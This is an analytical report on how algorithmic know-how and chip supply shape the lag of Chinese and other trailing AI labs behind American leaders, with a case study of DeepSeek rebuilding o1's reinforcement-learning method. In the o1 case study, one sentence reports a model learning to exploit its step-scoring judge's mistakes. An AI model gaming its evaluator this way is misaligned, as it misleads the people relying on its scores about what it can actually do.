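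They first ran ablation experiments, in which researchers swap out one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same performance. They tested common improvements of the period, such as better optimisers, activation functions and ways of encoding word order. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer architecture, multiplied to 21.7, but a small model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline.

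Patel and Han found a similar overlap. Their separate gains from better data and better model recipes would multiply to a 44-fold gain. But when they compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, the gain was about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. A frontier lab with ten secret innovations therefore probably has a smaller advantage than the product of their separate gains.

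Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain on small models. To find the rest, they trained networks of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, using both the transformer and the LSTM, the main architecture for language before 2017. For each architecture, they fitted a curve relating loss, L, to compute, C:

L − 1.9 = k × C<sup>−α</sup>

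The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, k is a constant, and α sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage widens as the models get bigger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At these values, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute raises its multiplier by a factor of about 2.4.

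The other invention whose value depends on scale is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, most labs followed OpenAI's rule, which favoured larger models. DeepMind showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of data should grow together. The two rules give nearly the same result for medium-sized training runs but very different results for large ones.

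Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a typical large training run of 2023 and get a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer contributes a factor of 352 and DeepMind's rule a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run a million times smaller, the total gain since 2012 is only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

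These results help quantify Davidson's point that such methods are worth less to a lab with few chips. Suppose a method gives a frontier lab a multiplier of 100, and its value grows with scale as the transformer's does. A follower whose training runs are a tenth of the size would get a multiplier of about 41, and a university group whose runs are a thousandth of the size would get about 7. Both would therefore gain less from the method's publication, and lose less from its secrecy, than the frontier lab's direct rivals. The difference is modest for the follower, since a multiplier of 41 is still enormous, so the argument applies much more strongly to universities and start-ups than to a lab the size of DeepSeek.

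The results also bear on Aschenbrenner's claim that secrecy would set followers back half an order of magnitude a year. Estimates of that rate based on past progress mostly reflect gains from the transformer and DeepMind's rule, both of which were public. Gundlach and colleagues show that a lab that discovered nothing new but trained larger transformers each year would appear to improve its methods by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Followers got this kind of "algorithmic progress" by adding chips. Estimating how far secrecy sets them back would require counting only the gains from methods they do not know, which nobody outside the frontier labs can do.

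However, this is a bold extrapolation from experiments that took three days on eight graphics cards. The curves have to hold over about five further orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two values of α is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the small-scale experiments. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that the matter is settled. It also points out that models improved a lot during the preceding year although training runs had hardly grown, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

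Gundlach and colleagues did not test data selection or any post-training methods, and their account stops in 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses some of what they left out. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant doubling of efficiency, but Forethought cites two studies in which its value rises with scale. The two studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, with one estimating sevenfold for a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the other twentyfold for a run of only 10<sup>20</sup>. Reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning seems to work badly below a certain scale, because a small model rarely produces a success to reward, but nobody has measured this carefully.

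Know-how about data may matter most to the labs with the fewest chips, unlike know-how about architecture, which matters most to those with the most. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped small models but, with enough compute, stopped helping or made results worse. If that holds generally, a frontier lab's secrets about filtering would be worth more to a small follower than to the lab itself.

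### What it took to discover the published methods

A trailing lab that cannot learn a method from others may be able to discover it independently if it has enough chips for the experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how many chips that takes. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of all the experiments in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

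Developing an innovation often takes very little computation. Google's researchers developed the transformer with about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% of its rated speed could repeat that work in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and can be shown to work without a full training run. Some of these did need a lot of hardware for a short time, because testing a way to coordinate hundreds of chips requires hundreds of chips.

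Barnett also found that a team with no more than eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations. A team limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 could also have developed about half. Barnett infers that American export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries' progress on methods, because those countries already have enough chips for experiments of this size.

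DeepSeek's own work fits the inference, although it also shows how little eight chips can do. Five of the 17 innovations in V3 came from DeepSeek, and four of those took around 10<sup>23</sup> operations each, far beyond either limit. The experiments on multi-head latent attention took 1.56 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which would have taken eight H100s about a year and a half but High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s only about a day and a half. Export controls have left Chinese labs with thousands of chips, so the limits Barnett considers are much stricter than the ones those labs face.

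Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek, which had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s in May 2026, would still have enough hardware for that, but a small start-up or a university would not.

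The greatest weakness of Barnett's figures is that they cover only the experiments that appear in successful papers. They leave out failed ideas, early trials and later checks that a method still helps in a large model. All the experiments in Barnett's list add up to about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would cost about $2 million on H100s running at 40% of rated speed and priced at $2 per hour, a typical rate according to Epoch AI. OpenAI spent roughly 2,500 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 alone, which suggests how much the figures could be missing.

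Not all of that money went on looking for better pretraining methods, but if even a tenth did, OpenAI spent about 250 times as much on the search in one year as all the published experiments behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would have cost. Either the published experiments are a very small part of the work needed to find better methods, or OpenAI was extraordinarily wasteful. Barnett points out that the figures could be lower still, since researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

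The list also excludes closed labs and all of post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. GPT-5's history suggests that post-training research can use a great deal of compute. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could not apply the new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 partly because it lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments must limit DeepSeek even more.

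Barnett's count gives a minor change to an activation function the same weight as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two inventions account for most of the gain up to 2023, so the compute those two required matters more than the median for all innovations. The transformer took about a day on one modern chip. DeepMind's rule for dividing compute took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, some 2,600 times as much.

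A small team could find the transformer's advantage over the LSTM because it was already visible in small models. But DeepMind's rule and OpenAI's earlier one give nearly the same result at around 10<sup>20</sup> operations, so a lab that never trained anything larger would have had no reason to suspect that the old rule was wrong.

### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

Barnett thinks a shortage of chips will hardly slow a rival's progress in methods, while Mertens and colleagues think a developer that is short of chips will fall behind. Both can be right, because Barnett is writing about discovering methods and Mertens and colleagues are writing mainly about training large models. A follower may discover a method with a few hundred chips and then need tens of thousands to train a model that makes full use of it. DeepSeek, for example, invented multi-head latent attention with relatively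 few chips, but two years later it could not train a model as large as the largest American ones.

The studies do conflict, though, over which labs benefit most from better methods. Mertens and colleagues find the largest savings among small models, while Gundlach and colleagues find that small models have gained least. This is partly because they mean different things by "small". The models that reached a score of 15% in the regression used around 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> operations, at least a thousand times as many as the largest LSTM in the scaling experiments.

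The two studies also measure different kinds of know-how. Much of the saving in the regression probably came from good data and help from teacher models, neither of which Gundlach and colleagues tested. The regression also assumes that each method's multiplier is the same at all scales. Mertens and colleagues checked this by letting β change from one period to the next. It was higher in the later periods, as one would expect if newer methods help more at larger scales, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

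The kind of know-how a follower has therefore matters as much as the amount. Better data and a good teacher model help a lab with few chips build a respectable small model. Better architectures and scaling rules help most at labs that already train very large models. A follower a year behind the frontier wants to match large models, so it would need those architectures and scaling rules as well as the chips to use them.

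The three studies also give some reason to expect that secrets will not last once a follower has plenty of chips. Forethought argues that a method whose advantage grows with scale becomes easier to find as experiments get larger. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at the scale of today's training runs. A follower that missed such a method when it had few chips could therefore find it on its own after getting many more.

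## Measured gaps in chips and in capability

Statistical studies of past models can show that labs differ in efficiency, but not how far behind a follower is in time. Other researchers measure this lag directly by finding the earlier American model that a new Chinese model matches. Their results allow a rough test of the view that followers lack only chips. One can calculate how far behind a lab would be with the leaders' know-how but fewer chips, then compare that with the measured lag.

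### How far behind the models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those figures cover models released up to about the end of 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January. This is nearly a comparison between the two countries, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

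The same 2026 comparison gives an average gap of 8 index points, which suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI calculates elsewhere that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points equal about seven months. For example, the two methods give different lags for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4, a lead of almost seven months at the same rate.

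The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a width equal to about nine months of progress. Some of the error shifts every model's score in the same direction and cancels out when models are compared, but a difference of two or three months between estimates still means little.

Followers outside China trail too. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released Medium 3, which scored 134.9. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored slightly higher eight months earlier.

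The American government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026), as the centre is known, used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and test tasks as questions. Each model i has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

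p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities to results from many benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks up when American models reached the same ability.

By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026, roughly level with GPT-5. The gap depended heavily on the task. V4 Pro scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems, the same as OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

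CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. The model, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to the six-month-old GPT-5.2 and matched Anthropic's four-month-old Opus 4.6 in hacking.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, tested only its hacking skills and did not estimate a lag in months. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a test of writing attacks on browser software, it scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

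The most recent figure is from late November, when Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. The estimates for 2026 run from four to nine months, all shorter than the 12 to 18 months that Liang reported to DeepSeek's investors in May.

### Why the tests may mislead

Public tests can make a trailing lab look closer to the leaders than it is, because developers choose which results to publish and can train on similar problems. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, including two that were not public, and found a lag of about eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which no developer can have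 trained on.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6-Sol on 19. A week later, government testers found it far behind at writing software attacks. American labs also select which benchmarks to publish and tune their models for them, so this distorts the comparison only if trailing labs do it more.

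Comparing release dates can also understate the lag. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so measuring from its release date leaves out four months. Chinese labs have unreleased models too. If American labs hold their models back for four months on average and Chinese labs for one, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one.

A percentage gap between models' scores reveals little about the lag in time unless we know how fast scores rise. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, and describes the gap as largely closed. Kimi K2.6 was only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index, but leading models had taken more than half a year to gain that 5%. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025. In December of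 that year, DeepSeek's V3.2 was still seven points below GPT-5.2, a lag of about six months.

The government tests may also overstate the lag. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so ordinary users get less from them on sensitive tasks than CAISI did. Hacking counts for a fifth of its V4 Pro score, though a follower's customers may care little about it. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The tests also cap how much text a model can produce on some tasks, regardless of price. V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, so a user with a fixed budget could run it more times.

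Unreleased models and tuning for tests probably matter more than these, since CAISI's own results show that tuning alone can hide six months of the gap. Liang's longer estimate may therefore be closer to the truth.

### How large the gap in chips is

Estimates of the chip gap differ even more, largely because they count different things. The oldest estimates count all the chips in each country. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. The United States would have about three times as many chips, and an even larger lead in computing power because the American chips are better.

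The Taiwanese report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) describes a newer estimate, from an October 2026 Epoch AI study, that adjusts for chip quality. The United States took 78% of the AI compute that came into use in the first half of the year. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, which makes the gap roughly eightfold. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, since factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. This method would count a chip in the wrong country if a smuggler sent it on to China from a third country.

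The gap in what each country's industry can make is far larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted by the Hudson Institute, estimates that American production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000, which makes American production 43 to 111 times larger. These figures show what Chinese labs would have if they could buy only from Huawei. Blablová and Rahman note that in 2025 ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for serving users and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

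The compute at a single site matters because a large training run needs many chips working together. Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

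Few figures exist for individual labs. The best known is Liang's claim that DeepSeek gets comparable results with about a twentieth of the American leaders' compute. For individual models, Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-5 (11 times as many), and 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok 4 (86 times as many). Epoch AI labels both American figures speculative.

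### Turning the gaps into months

Effective compute lets one express a gap in chips, a gap in know-how or both together as time. The calculation below is a rough original one, not a published estimate. Suppose the leader has k times the follower's compute and its methods are m times as efficient. Its effective compute is then k × m times the follower's. If the frontier's compute grows by a factor c each year and its methods improve by a factor a, the leader stood where the follower stands now

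T = 12 × ln(k × m) ÷ ln(c × a)

months ago. The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute.

If compute for frontier training grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with the leader's know-how but a twentieth of its chips would trail by ln 20 ÷ ln 13.5 = 1.15 years, or about 14 months. A lab with as many chips as the leader but methods a quarter as efficient, which was Liang's guess for Chinese labs in 2024, would trail by about six months. A know-how gap of 10 to 100 times, the range Aschenbrenner gave for the value of secrets, would put a lab about 11 to 21 months behind.

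Compute may be growing more slowly than that. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds 2.6-fold growth over a single year. Both figures cover all AI chips, so they are only a proxy for growth in the largest training runs. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 9.9-fold a year and every gap takes longer to close. The table applies that rate to the different measures of the chip gap.

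| Measure of the gap in chips | Leader's advantage | Lag if know-how is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators, United States and China, end of 2025 | 3 times | 6 months |
| Compute, United States and China, 2026 | 8 times | 11 months |
| Colossus 2 and Huawei's Inner Mongolia site | 14 times | 14 months |
| American leaders and DeepSeek, from Liang | 20 times | 16 months |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei | 25 times | 17 months |

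The number of chips is the crudest measure, and the only one that predicts a lag as short as the four to nine months found in tests. The other measures predict longer lags, so by those measures a shortage of chips would be more than enough to explain the whole lag.

### What the lag implies about know-how

The calculation also works in reverse. Given a lag and a gap in chips, one can solve for the gap in know-how:

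m = (c × a)<sup>T ÷ 12</sup> ÷ k

In the leaked transcript, Liang puts DeepSeek's lag at one to two years. With a twentyfold gap in chips and effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, a one-year lag gives an m of about 0.7, which would make DeepSeek's methods slightly better than the leaders'. A two-year lag implies that the leaders' methods are about nine times as efficient. Liang's estimate could therefore support either side of the debate over chips and know-how.

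The result depends even more on how fast methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The next table keeps the 20-fold gap in chips and varies the growth rates. A know-how gap below 1 means the follower has the better methods.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly progress in methods | Lag from chips alone | Know-how gap if the lag is 8 months | If it is 12 months | If it is 24 months |
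|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 14 months | 0.3 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 16 months | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2.6-fold | 3-fold | 18 months | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 10 months | 0.5 | 1.7 | 54 |
| 3.3-fold | 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 | 10 | 1,960 |

If methods improve threefold a year, a twentyfold gap in chips would by itself produce a lag of more than a year. Even a lag of 18 months, the top of the range in Yicai's account of Liang's talk, implies a know-how gap of only 1.6 times at the growth rates in the second row. Faster progress in methods reverses the conclusion, because each month of lag then represents a larger difference in effective compute and chips account for less of it. If methods improve 60-fold a year, a one-year lag implies that the leaders' methods are ten times as efficient. But a two-year lag would imply a gap of almost 2,000 times, which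 is hard to believe, so the 60-fold rate, the two-year lag or both must be wrong for DeepSeek.

Liang's "a twentieth" may instead mean a twentieth of the compute that the leaders used when they first got the same results, a reading that favours DeepSeek. If the leaders' methods have become three times as efficient in the year since, DeepSeek's methods would still be almost seven times as efficient as the leaders' current ones.

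Epoch AI's figures for individual models show the same surprising pattern. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, with an eleventh of the training compute. Progress shared by the whole field could explain this only if methods improved about 170-fold a year, far above the highest estimate that Barnett cites. Moonshot's methods may have been better than OpenAI's, but it is at least as likely that the estimate for GPT-5 is wrong, that Kimi K2.5 does better on benchmarks than in use, or that Moonshot used stronger models' outputs.

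### What the calculation leaves out

A lab uses only part of its chips to train any one model. Suppose a follower has a twentieth of the leader's research compute. If the follower devoted as large a share to final training runs as MiniMax did, and the leader devoted as small a share as OpenAI did, the follower's final run would be about an eighth or a ninth the size of the leader's. The expected lag would fall from 16 months to 11. However, the follower would have fewer chips left for the experiments that improve its methods, which would slow its later progress.

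National chip totals are an even weaker guide to what one model uses. CSIS argues that the totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one lab to match the Americans, and it thought China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips. Blablová and Rahman describe dozens of Chinese developers sharing the supply. The gap between the two countries' best labs can therefore be much larger than the eightfold gap between the countries.

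Chips used to serve customers aren't available for research, so the gap in research compute can differ from the gap in total chips. If the leader uses half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and the follower uses almost none, like Z.ai, a twentyfold gap in total chips shrinks to about tenfold in research. The gap widens if the follower devotes most of its chips to customers, like Alibaba. If a lab with a twentieth of OpenAI's chips used a tenth of them for research, the gap in research compute would be a hundredfold. At 9.9-fold annual growth, each doubling of the gap adds about three and a half months to the lag.

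Most of the chips DeepSeek had in May 2026 had arrived within the previous two months, too late to contribute much to V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April. The gap in chips was therefore probably wider when DeepSeek trained that model than it was in May, which makes a lag of only eight months even more surprising.

Distillation could explain much of the surprise, and it requires neither the leader's chips nor its methods. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of the practice, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency.

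The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than expected from its general scores. That is plausible, because a distilled model learns only what appears in its teacher's outputs, and the public versions of the American models have safeguards against being used for hacking.

Distillation could plausibly hide a real gap in know-how. At 9.9-fold annual growth, a follower with a twentieth of the leader's chips and equally efficient methods should trail by 16 months. To cut that lag to eight months, distillation would have to multiply the follower's effective compute by about 4. If the follower's own methods were also only a quarter as efficient as the leader's, the multiplier would have to be about 17. A short lag is therefore compatible with a large gap in know-how, if the follower can keep learning from the leader's models.

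## Cases: a withheld method rebuilt, and chip-rich labs that trail

A few labs have had plenty of one input and little of another, so their histories help separate the causes of a lag, which the length of the lag cannot show. In late 2024 DeepSeek lacked a method that OpenAI had used and would not explain. Meta and xAI have owned more chips than almost any other developer and still trail. Since 2025 DeepSeek has also struggled to get suitable hardware for training and serving models that it knows how to design.

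### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, the first widely available reasoning model. OpenAI disclosed in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Two graphs showed that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose steadily with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent on each problem. o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model.

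OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, the way it scored the model's attempts or the amount of compute. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary the model wrote. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's reasoning. But it published a few complete examples, in which the model tried an approach, noticed a mistake and started again.

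Outside researchers proposed at least four explanations for how o1 worked. OpenAI might have trained o1 on its own successful answers, used a second model to score each step of its reasoning, taught o1 to search through many possible continuations as chess programs do, or spliced mistakes and corrections together into artificial examples. Several experts favoured the step-by-step scoring. A lab trying to match o1 knew roughly what kind of method to look for, but still had to find out which version worked.

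### How DeepSeek rebuilt the method

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November, about two months after o1's, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a simpler method than most outsiders had guessed.

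DeepSeek's researchers began with V3-Base, the pretrained model behind V3, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. A set of rules rewarded correct answers and the required layout, without judging the reasoning. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compared each answer's reward, r<sub>i</sub>, with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

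A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here A<sub>i</sub> is the answer's "advantage" (unrelated to the A in effective compute). Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The older standard algorithm estimates expected rewards with a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained. GRPO doesn't need that second model, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

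This was enough to produce long, careful reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had shown it examples of self-correction. But this version, R1-Zero, wrote text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples, more rounds of reinforcement learning and about 800,000 further training samples. Three quarters of the 800,000 samples were reasoning problems that an intermediate version of the model had solved correctly.

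The researchers compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024, mostly using scores that OpenAI had reported.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 (held after R1's release) | 80% | 75% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
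| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 roughly matched o1 on competition problems, the kind of task its training rewarded, but was well behind on factual recall, which depends more on pretraining. Rebuilding the withheld method therefore closed the part of the gap that the method had created but left much of the rest.

Much of what DeepSeek had to learn was which approaches to avoid. *DeepSeek-R1* describes early trials of reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and never improved much. Reinforcement learning began to help only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. The researchers also tried scoring individual steps, which many outsiders thought was OpenAI's secret. They found it hard to define a step or judge whether one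 was correct, and the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A lab that scored individual steps, or tested the right method only on a small model, could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning did not work.

### What the rebuilding cost

The training took 147,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with the first American export controls. At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000. DeepSeek used 512 chips at a time, so the whole job would have taken 12 days of continuous running.

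But the base model cost far more. According to CSIS, V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at the same price, so the reasoning stage added only about 5% to the compute. Both figures leave out salaries, failed attempts and preliminary work. Before applying its recipe to the large model, DeepSeek tested it on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, and the published total does not include those tests.

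DeepSeek also needed hardware for this work, and estimates of how much it owned vary widely. CSIS reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, estimated that in early 2025 DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is hard to reconcile with the total of about 20,000 chips that Liang gave investors in May 2026, although 30,000 of the chips in SemiAnalysis' count were H20s, a weaker model. On either estimate, DeepSeek had far more hardware than the $294,000 cost of rebuilding o1 would suggest.

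### Whether DeepSeek copied o1's answers

Training on o1's outputs would have been an easier route. Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* reports that researchers at OpenAI believed some rivals were doing this. If DeepSeek did, R1 would be evidence about distillation and would reveal little about how hard the method was to rediscover.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek, during peer review of its paper for the journal Nature, told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure of this. But he said other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without such examples.

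The paper's experiments support him. V3-Base's training text included many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but it ran only to July 2024, before o1 came out. The researchers also applied their method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After this training, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, while Alibaba's own instruction-trained version solved 7.9%. Neither base model could have learned o1's reasoning from the web. DeepSeek may still have used OpenAI's outputs at some later stage, but reinforcement learning evidently works without them.

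In the same week as DeepSeek's release, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) described a Moonshot AI model that matched o1 with similarly simple reinforcement learning. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did without step-by-step scoring and tree search. Alibaba had released a weaker reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November. When several competitors reach similar results within months, it is more likely that a good team could work out the method than that one of them was lucky or had a spy.

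### What a demonstration gives away

This case fits well with Yao Shunyu's confidence that Chinese teams can rebuild anything once someone has shown it to be possible. Before September 2024, a lab thinking of committing heavily to reinforcement learning for reasoning had to weigh it against many other ideas, uncertain which would work. OpenAI's post removed most of that uncertainty by describing the general approach, how large the gains were, and how results kept improving with more compute. This is what a research manager most needs to know before assigning people and chips.

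Suppose a lab has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. If it tests them in random order, it will take five and a half months on average to find the right one. If a rival's announcement reveals which idea works, even without details, that falls to one month. The time saved could be greater still, because a lab that doesn't know an idea works might give up on it after a disappointing first trial, and DeepSeek's first trials, on small models, were disappointing.

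If this is right, a frontier lab protects its lead better by hiding that a result exists than by hiding the method behind it. OpenAI's earlier history is consistent with this. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later became o1, but outsiders could not tell how well it worked. DeepSeek rebuilt the method 14 months after that report, which is within Mansfield's range for industrial leaks, but only four months after the public demonstration. The four-month figure may exaggerate DeepSeek's speed, since its researchers had invented GRPO in early 2024 and already used it to improve a mathematics model.

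A published method spreads even faster. Five days after R1's release, a university group in Hong Kong described long chains of thought and self-correction in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 8,000 mathematics problems. The group must have started before it read DeepSeek's paper, but others built on that paper. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's research on reinforcement learning for language models. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the paper's referees, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve its algorithms.

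### Why o1 may have been unusually easy to rebuild

The method was simple, its effects were visible to anyone who used the product, and it needed little compute once a lab had a strong base model. R1 appeared during what Amodei called the "crossover point", when small sums spent on reinforcement learning still produced large gains. Answers to mathematics and programming problems could also be scored reliably and for free. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that they had no way to score writing as reliably, and that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

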